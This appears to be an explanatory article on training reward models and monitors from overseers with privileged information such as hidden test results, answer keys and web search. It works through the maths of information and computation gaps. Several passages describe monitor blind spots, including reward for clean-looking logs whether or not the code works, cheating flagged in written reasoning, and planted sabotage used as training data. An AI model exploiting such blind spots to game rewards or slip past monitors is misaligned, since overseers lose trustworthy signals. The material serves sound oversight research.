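# Training reward models and monitors with information they will not have in use

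## Reward models, monitors and the overseers who label for them

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI model. Developers use the scores to train the other model or to pick the best of several answers it has produced. A monitor checks the outputs, written reasoning or internal activity of a model already in use, and flags anything that looks unwanted. Both reward models and monitors learn from labels, which are recorded verdicts on examples, such as "correct", "harmful" or "better than the other one". The overseer is the person, program or AI model that produces those labels. Overseers can often see information that the reward model or monitor will not have. When they base a label on that information, the reward model or monitor is trained to reproduce the verdict without seeing the evidence for it.

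Coding agents provide a simple example. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, opening and editing files, running commands and finally submitting a change. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) collected many such attempts and labelled each one by running tests that the agent had not seen, which fail on the broken code and should pass once the fault is gone. They then trained a reward model on these labels. It reads the transcript of an attempt, which contains the task, the agent's actions and the output of the agent's commands. It answers YES (resolved) or NO (unresolved), and the probability it gives to YES serves as a score between 0 and 1. The reward model runs no code, so it has to judge from the transcript whether tests it cannot see would pass.

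A reward model that judges code without running tests can be useful because testing requires a working copy of the software and a good set of tests, and many projects have neither. Test results also don't show which of two passing attempts is better. Shum and colleagues used their reward model to choose among 32 attempts at each task, which raised one agent's score from 51.6% to 62.0% on a standard set of 500 software problems. They also used it as part of the reward while training an agent.

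Evaluators include reward models, monitors, and the models that other authors call judges or verifiers. The policy is the model whose outputs the evaluator scores, in this case the coding agent. Privileged information is information that is available during labelling or training but never available to the evaluator in use, in this case the test results.

### How the training works

Most reward models learn from pairs. The overseer sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Write $r(q,a)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $a$ on prompt $q$, with $a^{+}$ for the preferred answer and $a^{-}$ for the rejected one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

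$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,a^{+}) - r(q,a^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, the model's estimate that the overseer would prefer $a^{+}$. If the preferred answer leads by two points, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores to reduce it. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

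Training doesn't require pairs when answers are simply right or wrong. The evaluator outputs a probability that the answer is right, and the loss (cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. For a correct answer, the loss is 0.11 if the evaluator outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. The YES-or-NO model for coding agents is an evaluator of this kind.

Neither loss accounts for how the overseer reached the verdict. A label from an expert with the answer key is treated the same way as a label from someone guessing. The choice of overseer still matters a great deal because it determines what can be learned from the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels, and notes that such choices determine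 which distinctions a reward model can pick up.

Monitors come in two common forms. One is a language model prompted to judge whether text is, say, an attempted cyberattack. It needs no special training, but it can double the running cost if it is as capable as the model it monitors. The cheaper form is a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers that model already computes while processing text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the short examples, and others came from synthetic conversations. The training loss is again cross-entropy.

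The system then steps in when a probe's score exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving a weight of 50 to false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms over harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Real attacks are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers monitoring during use alongside audits before deployment and investigations of incidents afterwards. Labels can also be used to measure how much a monitor misses. AISI compared its monitor's flags with cases of cheating on capability tests that people had identified by hand, and it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

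### What the overseer has and the evaluator lacks

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, give a medical example of privileged information. Biopsy results can help train a classifier of medical images without ever being one of its inputs. In the clinic, the classifier has to work without a biopsy because its purpose is to spare patients the procedure. For language models, *Le Critique* (2026) mentions correct answers, grading rubrics and hidden states of the environment. There are other kinds, and the reasons the evaluator doesn't have the information in use differ from kind to kind.

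The simplest kind of extra information is a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reference-free evaluator's reward as a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based evaluator's reward as a function of those two and the correct answer. Collections of training problems come with answers, but most users' questions do not, since a user who already had the answer would seldom need to ask.

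Reward models and monitors usually go without a rubric or written policy in use because reading it every time takes more computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers build a traditional safety classifier: people curate thousands of examples under a written policy, and the classifier, which "never actually sees the safety policy", has to infer the rules from them. The model OpenAI released with that description instead takes the policy as an input every time, which requires more computation. In some launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning with its internal version. Yet OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the model that reads the policy. One possible explanation, which OpenAI does not give, is that a policy stays the same from case to case, so a classifier can learn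 it from enough labels. This would not work for a reference answer, which changes with every question and is not contained in the labels on other questions.

Test and tool results are unavailable in use because of speed as well as cost. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls test execution an important bottleneck in training coding agents. The evaluator in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) scores an agent's next action before the agent takes it, so it has no result to look at. For the training data, the researchers replayed candidate actions and recorded what happened, and a teacher model then labelled the actions using a rubric. A small model learned to predict the outcomes.

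The labeler's extra information can also come from web search. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet look up the names, dates and citations in long answers by other models and label each as supported or not. They trained probes on those labels to flag fabricated details while an answer is still being written, without searching. Search would be too slow for this, since a single sentence can contain tens of claims and each claim can take several queries. The labels were imperfect even with search. A human annotator who also searched the web agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50.

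Sometimes the overseer knows the correct label because they created the error or behaviour being labelled. To check their labels further, Obeso and colleagues planted factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their labelling system caught 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. Researchers can also plant misbehaviour to get training data for monitors, because real misbehaviour is scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from the problem that developers have plenty of ordinary examples and only a few misaligned ones. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for probes is almost always synthetic. For example, a researcher might secretly instruct a model to sabotage a task and label everything it then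 writes as sabotage. The monitor receives the writing without the instruction, and in deployment no researcher knows the hidden cause.

Such labels can also be wrong if the attempt to plant the property fails. For one of their test sets, Kramár and colleagues had a model disguise attack requests as stories. They recognised that the rewriting might make a harmful request harmless, so they used another model to check that the replies were harmful.

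A model's developer can inspect its activations, but an outside evaluator of a closed model sees only text because the developer keeps the weights private. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" that shares the assistant's internals and learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour, with rewards for answers that match what the assistant did. Two external models trained on the same data did substantially worse. This suggests that the internals contain information the text lacks, but the external models also differ from the observer in other ways that could have affected the result.

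No evaluator can see an outcome that hasn't happened yet, whatever its budget. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model predicts whether an event will happen by some date, and a resolver later determines whether it did, using information that was "causally unavailable at prediction time". Ordinary work with a chatbot has the same structure on a smaller scale. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, counts an agent's misreading of its instructions only when the developer later objects in the conversation. An evaluator that scores the agent's reply as it appears can't see that objection. Developers also reject work or fix the code themselves without comment. The transcript doesn't record this, but a developer labelling their own sessions would know about it.

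### Weak overseers, and overseers who are merely more skilled

Much work on AI oversight concerns the opposite imbalance, in which the overseer is less capable than the model it supervises. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, for example, GPT-4o effectively monitored the written reasoning of the stronger o3-mini for signs of cheating on coding tasks. The worry in such cases is that the overseer's labels are poor, and that a stronger model trained on them will learn to satisfy an overseer that can be fooled. When the overseer has privileged information, its labels may be excellent, but the evaluator cannot reconstruct them. More information improves a weak overseer's labels, but it can move the labels of an overseer who already has an advantage further from anything the evaluator could work out. This difference is inferred from the two set-ups and is not a published finding. An overseer can also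 be less capable than the model and still have privileged information, as when someone who could never solve a hard mathematics problem marks solutions to it with the answer key.

A large language model may judge a prompt better than a small probe because it is more skilled, even when both have the same information. *VerifyBench* separates the effects of skill and information. Its 2,000 items are half correct and half incorrect, so guessing yields 50%. With the reference answer in view, Llama-3.2-3B judged 61% of the items correctly and the larger Qwen3-32B judged 96%, a difference in skill because both models had the same information. When Yan and colleagues took the reference answer away from Qwen3-32B, its accuracy fell to 79%.

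Even that fall is partly due to the evaluator's limited skill, because a mathematics problem determines its answer and a better model could work it out. This is a computation gap, in which the evaluator's input determines the label but the evaluator cannot yet derive it. An information gap is the part of the label that the input does not determine, however capable the evaluator becomes. The coding case has both. A careful reader of the transcript can spot many bugs without running anything. But Shum and colleagues point out that tests taken from real projects are often overly specific, and sometimes unrelated to the issue the agent was supposed to fix. If a test requires a particular error message that the task never mentions, even a careful reader cannot predict the result.

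Any evaluator that learns from a better-informed overseer raises two questions. The first is when the labels transfer, meaning that learning from them improves the evaluator's judgment even though it lacks the overseer's information. The second is when this information gap produces a blind spot, a class of cases that the evaluator always gets wrong in the same direction, so that the errors do not average out. For example, a coding agent might make a kind of change that reads well in the transcript but reliably fails the tests. If the reward model always scores such changes highly, training on those scores encourages the agent to make more of them.

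## What an evaluator can learn from labels it could not have produced

In this section, $x$ is what the evaluator sees, $z$ is what only the overseer sees, and $y$ is the label the overseer makes from both. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives the field's standard example. A hospital wants to predict, before an operation, how the patient will be three months after it. Its records of past patients contain what doctors knew beforehand ($x$), measurements from during and after the surgery ($z$), and the outcome ($y$). For a new patient, the predictor gets only $x$. With coding agents, $x$ is the transcript, $z$ is the result of the hidden tests, and $y$ is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed.

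### How training arrives at the average label

Suppose two coding attempts produce transcripts with the same evidence about whether the code works, but one attempt passes the hidden tests and the other fails. The evaluator has to give both the same score, because its score depends only on $x$. No single score matches both labels, so training leads to a score between them.

With squared loss, the compromise is the average. Let $m(x) = E[y|x]$ be the conditional mean, which is the average label among all cases that look the same to the evaluator. If the evaluator gives those cases the score $f(x)$, its expected loss on them is

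$$E\big[(f(x)-y)^2 \,\big|\, x\big] = \big(f(x)-m(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y|x).$$

This follows from writing $f(x)-y$ as $(f(x)-m(x)) + (m(x)-y)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because $m(x)-y$ averages to zero among those cases. Training can change only the first term on the right, which is zero when $f(x)=m(x)$.

The same score minimizes log loss. If a share $p$ of the cases are correct, the expected loss for a score $f$ is $-p\log f-(1-p)\log(1-f)$, and its slope in $f$ is $(f-p)/\big(f(1-f)\big)$. The slope is negative when $f$ is below $p$ and positive when $f$ is above it, so the minimum is at $f=p$. When labels are 0 or 1, $p$ is also the average label.

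*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the general theory. A loss is "strictly proper" if a forecaster can minimise the expected loss only by reporting the true probabilities, and both losses above have this property for 0-or-1 labels. The paper also gives a theorem that, for forecasts that depend on an input $x$, a loss is strictly proper exactly when only the true distribution of $y$ given $x$ minimises its expected value over all inputs.

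The privileged information enters through the average:

$$E[y|x] = \sum_z P(z|x)\, E[y|x,z].$$

The evaluator learns the overseer's verdict averaged over every $z$ the overseer might have seen, weighted by how often each occurs with $x$. Bokov and colleagues use the same averaging to turn a predictor that needs privileged information into one that can run without it. Training on the labels does this averaging implicitly, without requiring a model of $z$. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a matching result for a model that copies a teacher's whole distribution over next tokens.

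The pairwise loss for reward models works similarly because it is log loss applied to the probability $\sigma(r(q,a^{+})-r(q,a^{-}))$. If an overseer with the answer key prefers the first of two equally plausible proofs in half of all such pairs, training pushes the difference between their scores towards zero. If the rate is three quarters, the difference tends towards $\ln 3$, about 1.1. This holds as long as a single score per answer can fit all the preference rates at once.

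Some researchers define their evaluator's target as a conditional mean from the outset. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) studies reward models that score a mathematical solution after each step. Because the later steps don't exist yet, it defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. *Future-as-Label* trains its forecaster by reinforcement learning with the log score as the reward. The expected reward is highest when the forecaster reports the event's probability given the information available at the time.

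### An example with 1,000 transcripts

Suppose an overseer runs hidden tests on 1,000 coding attempts. Some transcripts have clean logs, and the others have messy logs full of warnings and retries. Suppose also that nothing else in the transcripts is evidence of whether the code works.

| Log | Transcripts | Correct | Incorrect | Ideal score | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 600 | 540 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
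| Messy | 400 | 120 | 280 | 0.3 | 0.084 |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 340 | | 0.138 |

The ideal evaluator outputs 0.9 for every clean log and 0.3 for every messy one. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts the 600 attempts with clean logs and rejects the other 400. It judges 540 + 280 = 820 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, or 82%. A 0-or-1 label with mean $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average squared error (the Brier score) is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.138. No other scores based on the same transcripts can do better.

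The evaluator is also perfectly calibrated, since exactly 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct, as are exactly 30% of those it scores at 0.3. Yet it accepts all 60 failures that have clean logs, because they get the same 0.9 as the 540 successes. The developer could reject those failures only by setting the threshold above 0.9, which would also reject the 540 successes. This makes sense only if accepting a failure is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a success. If a developer used the scores to train a policy, the policy would earn reward for clean logs whether or not its code worked.

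Calibration alone is a weak measure of how useful an evaluator is. An evaluator that outputs 0.66 for every attempt is also perfectly calibrated, because 660 of the 1,000 are correct, but it doesn't distinguish between attempts. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a method from meteorology for splitting the error into parts. It starts with the error of always forecasting the overall average, here 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, subtracts a term for how well the forecasts discriminate between cases, and adds a term for miscalibration. For the ideal evaluator, the discrimination term is 0.086 and the miscalibration term is zero, so the error is again 0.138. For the evaluator that always outputs 0.66, both terms are zero and the error stays at 0.224.

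### What more data and more ability can fix

Real evaluators do worse than the ideal one. Let $R(f)$ be the average squared error of an evaluator $f$. Let $f_{\mathcal V}$ be the best evaluator that a given model could become with unlimited data, and $\hat f$ the one that training produces from a finite set of labels. Then

$$R(\hat f)=\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(y|x)]}_{\text{floor}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal V})-E[\mathrm{Var}(y|x)]}_{\text{limited ability}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_{\mathcal V})}_{\text{limited data}}.$$

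For example, an evaluator trained on only a few transcripts might output 0.8 for clean logs and 0.4 for messy ones. Each score is off by 0.1, which raises the error by 0.01 to 0.148. Training on more labels would remove that 0.01. The error of a model too simple to distinguish clean logs from messy ones would stay at 0.224 no matter how many labels it was trained on.

Statisticians and economists make the same division. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) separates "epistemic" loss from an irreducible loss that is the same for every model. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) separates the irreducible error for a given set of features from error due to the kind of prediction rule allowed. It proposes measuring a model by the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that it achieves. Against the constant score of 0.66, the evaluator with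 scores of 0.8 and 0.4 achieves 88%. The ideal evaluator achieves 100% and still accepts the 60 failures.

The floor can also contain ordinary labelling mistakes. By the law of total variance,

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(y|x)] = E[\mathrm{Var}(y|x,z)] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(E[y|x,z]\,\big|\,x\big)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variation that remains among labels when $x$ and $z$ are fixed, as when two annotators read the same search results and disagree. The second term is the information gap, which exists only because the evaluator lacks $z$. If the overseer applies a fixed rule to $x$ and $z$ without mistakes, the first term is zero and the floor equals the information gap.

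Trained reward models may not predict the conditional mean. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests a closely related property, whether the score partway through a response equals the average of the final scores that could follow. If it did, the later change in score would be uncorrelated with the current score. The paper finds a positive correlation and concludes that the model does not use all the information in its input. At least part of such a model's error is therefore above the floor.

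### Why a more capable evaluator has the same floor

A developer can make the evaluator larger, let it reason for longer, or sample ten verdicts and take a vote. All of these are further computation on $x$. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that for any function $t$,

$$I(t(x);y) \le I(x;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The corresponding statement for squared error is $E[\mathrm{Var}(y|t(x))] \ge E[\mathrm{Var}(y|x)]$. In the example, no analysis of a clean log can pick out the 60 failures, because their logs don't differ from the other 540 in anything related to failure. Running a test or searching the web is another matter, since it adds something new to $x$.

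*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applies the inequality to language models acting as judges. In one case, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage included a range of prices per square foot. Had the passages contained nothing about cost, the same reply would have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply has the same input in both situations, so it gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one.

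Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it does not flag, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. These results are what one would expect near a floor, but they do not prove that one exists. Kumar and colleagues call the result a plateau over a narrow range of judges, and a judge can also know some of the facts from its training.

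Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, tried to estimate a ceiling directly, in work on ordinary classifiers. Their teacher decides which measurement to buy next, for instance which medical test to order for a patient. It can see the diagnosis and the results of tests that nobody has ordered yet, while the student has only the results so far. Among patients who look the same to the student, the teacher's choices vary, and the student does best by always making the most common one. The highest possible rate of agreement with the teacher is therefore

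$$E_x\Big[\max_a P(a^{*}=a\,|\,x)\Big],$$

where $a^{*}$ is the teacher's choice. The same formula applied to the 1,000 transcripts gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, the accuracy of the ideal evaluator.

Meng and colleagues put this ceiling between 0.30 and 0.53, depending on the dataset, by comparing the teacher's choices for cases with similar records. Changing the student's architecture moved its average accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Even a student trained on the test cases' own labels closed only 16% to 54% of its gap to the teacher. They conclude that the gap is mainly informational. But their estimate assumes that similar records call for similar choices. If the right test depended on a patient's record in such an intricate way that patients with similar records needed different tests, the method would count a computation gap as an information gap.

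The inequality also needs a qualification for trained models. An evaluator computes its score from $x$ and its weights, which carry information from its training cases. If this includes information about $z$, the evaluator can do better than $x$ alone would permit. Whether the weights can carry information about $z$ depends on which of three kinds of privileged information $z$ is. The division below combines several published results and does not come from any one of them.

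### Information that the input determines

In the most favourable case, $z$ is a function of $x$, so $x$ leaves no uncertainty about $z$ ($H(z|x)=0$). If the label is a fixed function of $x$ and $z$, it is then also a fixed function of $x$ alone, and the floor is zero. The correct answer to a well-posed mathematics problem is privileged information of this kind. An answer key saves the overseer the work of solving the problem, but it adds no information that the problem doesn't already determine.

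Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this idea in *ViCuR*. Their model answers questions about images and videos, and its teacher also reads written cues, such as a description of the geometric relations in a diagram. They assume that the cues depend only on the image and the question, so the teacher has no information that the student couldn't extract from them. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, because the person or model that writes the cues can add information. Giving the teacher cues instead of reference answers raised average scores by 1.19 and 1.24 points on models of two sizes.

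Tian and colleagues contrast the cues with reference answers, which they regard as beyond the student's ability. But the answer to a geometry problem, like the cues, is determined by the diagram and the question. On the strict definition, both belong here, and the advantage of cues is that a student can learn to compute them more easily.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide the mathematics for this difference. They begin with a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors, for instance every function that a certain neural network can represent. They then define

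$$H_{\mathcal V}(y|x)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V} E\big[-\log f(y|x)\big],$$

where $f(y|x)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true label after seeing $x$. This is the lowest log loss that the predictors in the set can reach. The usable information in $x$ is the amount by which seeing $x$ lowers that loss, compared with having no input at all, so it measures how much $x$ helps those predictors in particular. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the two quantities reduce to ordinary entropy and mutual information. A larger set can only lower $H_{\mathcal V}(y|x)$, and it can never bring it below the ordinary entropy $H(y|x)$.

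With these definitions, both gaps have exact forms in log loss:

$$\text{computation gap}=H_{\mathcal V}(y|x)-H(y|x), \qquad \text{information gap}=H(y|x)-H(y|x,z).$$

Suppose half of a set of mathematical solutions are correct and an evaluator can't tell which. Its best output is 0.5 for every solution, which gives a loss of one bit per solution. A perfect solver has a loss of zero on the same inputs. The information gap is therefore zero for both evaluators, and the first evaluator's entire loss is computation gap.

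Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how large a computation gap can be. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in the ordinary sense, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. For a reader who can't break the code, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information. Decrypting it creates usable information without violating the data-processing inequality. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing adds no new information about the label and only makes the existing information easier to use.

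Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a smaller example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", a question that can be answered from the word alone. Over ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably answered 1.

A computation gap can be hard to recognise from an evaluator's outputs. Until the evaluator can solve a problem, the best score it can give is the average label among the problems it cannot tell apart from that one, just as if the answer were missing from the input.

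More ability requires more data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample, and one term of the bound grows with the richness of $\mathcal V$. That term is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many labels. A model flexible enough to represent the solution may therefore still need many labels to find it.

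### A rule that all cases share

Privileged information can also be a rule that is the same in every case, during training and in use, such as a written content policy. The transcript under review doesn't contain the policy, and the evaluator couldn't work out its exact terms from the transcript alone. But every label is the result of applying the same rule $z_0$, so the evaluator's target is the function $E[y|x,z_0]$, which its weights can come to represent. If the rule settles every case, the floor is zero here too. This would account for why OpenAI's classifiers do well on policies that were never in their input.

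*EDGE-OPD* (2026) finds something similar in language models trained to match a copy of themselves that has extra text in its prompt. A model can absorb background information or a persona this way, but when the extra text is a worked answer to one problem, the model can instead pick up words specific to that answer. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) also reports that its model learns shared rules well.

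Training can teach an evaluator only the parts of a rule that affect the labels. If a policy has a clause on medical dosages but none of the labelled conversations mentions a dosage, training gives the evaluator no evidence about that clause. *EDGE-OPD* reports a similar problem in teaching a model a new identity. The versions trained without guidance never produced the new name during training, so there was nothing to reinforce, and they never learned it. If the policy is revised, the evaluator's weights still reflect the old version until someone retrains it.

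A rule also has to apply to all cases that look the same to the evaluator. Suppose one company lets its chatbot discuss drug doses, another forbids it, and an evaluator scores equal numbers of conversations from each. If the input doesn't show which company a conversation belongs to, the ideal score for a reply about doses is 0.5, which is wrong for both companies. Adding the company's name to the input solves the problem because the evaluator can then learn a separate rule for each company.

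### A fact about one case only

In the remaining case, $z$ differs between cases that look the same to the evaluator, it changes the label, and the weights contain nothing about it. Examples are a private fact about the user, the contents of a file the evaluator never receives, or an event that happens after the evaluator gives its score. The information gap then remains above zero, however large the evaluator is and however many labels it is trained on. For example, the outcome of a patient's surgery depends partly on events in the operating theatre, which other patients' records can't reveal.

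*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction for models that make predictions from a small dataset given as input. It calls extra information "model-limited" when the model could in principle compute it from the dataset but lacks the capacity. "Data-limited" information, such as the exact settings of the program that generated the data, can't be inferred from such a small dataset.

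The evaluator still learns from such labels how often each outcome occurs, given the information it has. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to events that happen 70% of the time is doing the job well, even without knowing which 30% won't happen. But the evaluator's score is misleading if a developer treats it as a verdict on an individual case.

### Cases near the boundaries

It is harder to say whether an evaluator can learn to check facts about the world. A judge checking a person's date of birth without web access has no evidence in $x$, but it may remember the date from training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study "arbitrary" facts like this, which follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. They find no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear several times in the training text, or on systematic facts such as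 arithmetic.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least the share of its training examples whose fact appears exactly once, apart from some correction terms. That share is Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample has missed altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The proof shows that errors in deciding whether a statement is valid, a task close to an evaluator's own, imply errors in the text a model writes. An evaluator can therefore absorb a famous person's birthday into its weights as it would a shared rule, while an unknown person's birthday remains a fact about one case. A new model trained on more text can do better on the facts in between, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the gain comes from more data rather than more processing of the same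 input.

Often $x$ doesn't determine $z$ but does contain a faint trace of it. Suppose that in 100 of the 600 clean logs the agent skipped one of its usual checks, and that 40 of the 60 failures are among those 100. An evaluator that notices this would output 0.6 for the 100 and 0.96 for the other 500. At a threshold of 0.5 it would still accept all 60 failures, but at 0.7 it would reject 40 of them, along with 60 successes. Its Brier score would fall from 0.138 to 0.127, which is the true floor in this version of the example, so an evaluator that stays at 0.138 has a computation gap of 0.011. Several models that all miss the skipped check would agree closely with one another, so a plateau like the one Kumar and colleagues found can't show which kind of gap is left. A trace helps only if it also occurs in use. If the overseer's test setup leaves a mark only in the training transcripts, the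 evaluator will learn to rely on a mark that is absent in use.

Detecting a forged receipt can be a problem of computation or of missing information. Suppose a customer claims a refund with a photograph of a receipt, but the shop's payment records, which only the overseer can check, show no such sale. If the forgery has a flaw, such as a total that doesn't match the items, a careful evaluator can find it, so the gap is one of computation. If the forgery is perfect, the same image could have come from a real purchase, and the evaluator has to give both the same score. When 2 in 100 such receipts are forged, that score is 0.98. It depends on the forgery rate in the training data. If forgeries become ten times as common, the correct score falls to 0.80, although the images haven't changed. A digital signature on the receipt would make the problem solvable by computation again, because the evaluator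 could check every receipt with the same public key.

An evaluator can disagree with the label on a lucky guess and still be right given the evidence. Suppose a model happens to guess a stranger's birthday. The overseer looks up the date and labels the answer correct. An evaluator that doesn't know the date outputs about 1/365, as it would for any other guess. That is a large error on this one label, but it is the right score for what the evaluator can see, because training on many such guesses averages out the luck.

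But averaging doesn't remove a bias built into the labels. If the overseer marks every answer either right or wrong, "I don't know" gets a zero, and the evaluator learns to score it below a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading it is never best to abstain, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question, then giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ a wrong answer loses nine points, so the birthday guess averages about −9. An evaluator trained with squared loss on those grades would score "I don't know" above the guess, without any new information about birthdays.

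## Whether extra information in training makes the trained model better

An evaluator trained on a limited number of labels usually does worse than its input would allow. A developer who kept the privileged information $z$ for every training case, such as the logs of the hidden tests, can give it to the learning algorithm as well as using it to produce the labels. This can't reduce the lowest possible error, because the finished evaluator still sees only $x$, but it might help the evaluator get close to that error with fewer labels or less training. Researchers still disagree about whether it does.

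### Using extra information to mark the hard examples

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed "learning using privileged information" in 2009. Their learner receives triplets $(x_i, z_i, y_i)$ in training and must produce a predictor that needs only $x$. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* describes two early demonstrations. In one, $x$ was a protein's amino-acid sequence and $z$ its three-dimensional structure. In the other, $x$ was an image of a handwritten digit and $z$ a short poetic description of it.

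Their algorithm, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and tries to keep every training example at a set distance from it. With labels of +1 and −1 and $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$, an ordinary SVM minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ falls short of the required distance. It is zero for an example that meets that distance and above 1 for an example on the wrong side of the boundary. An ordinary SVM finds all $n$ slack values along with the boundary. SVM+ instead computes them from the privileged information, as $\xi_i=\langle w^{*},z_i\rangle+b^{*}$. It penalizes $\|w^{*}\|^2$ to keep this function simple, and uses the function only during training.

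Suppose a coding attempt failed its hidden tests only because a server timed out, so it is labeled a failure even though its transcript looks like a success. An ordinary SVM may shift its boundary to fit this example. SVM+ can learn from the test logs that time-outs are associated with large slack, and leave the boundary where it was.

*Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) explains the gain that Vapnik and Vashist expected. If a teacher supplied the true slack values, the corrected problem would be separable, meaning that some boundary fits every training example. With $n$ training examples, the standard bound on the difference between training error and true error shrinks like $1/n$ for separable problems and like $1/\sqrt n$ for others. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 examples at the faster rate give the same bound as a million at the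 slower rate.

No real teacher can supply slack values, so the gain depends on whether a function much simpler than the decision boundary can predict them from $z$. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that the proof applies only to SVMs whose decision rules come from one mathematical family (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and that nobody has extended it to models in general.

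### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Generalised distillation, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues introduced with Vapnik as a co-author, works with any kind of model. Distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model outputs. Here the developer first trains a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y$ from $z$. The teacher then produces a "soft label" for each training case, $s_i=\sigma(f_t(z_i)/T)$, where the temperature $T$ controls how far the probabilities move away from 0 and 1. Finally, the student learns from $x$ alone by minimising

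$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates the teacher rather than the true labels.

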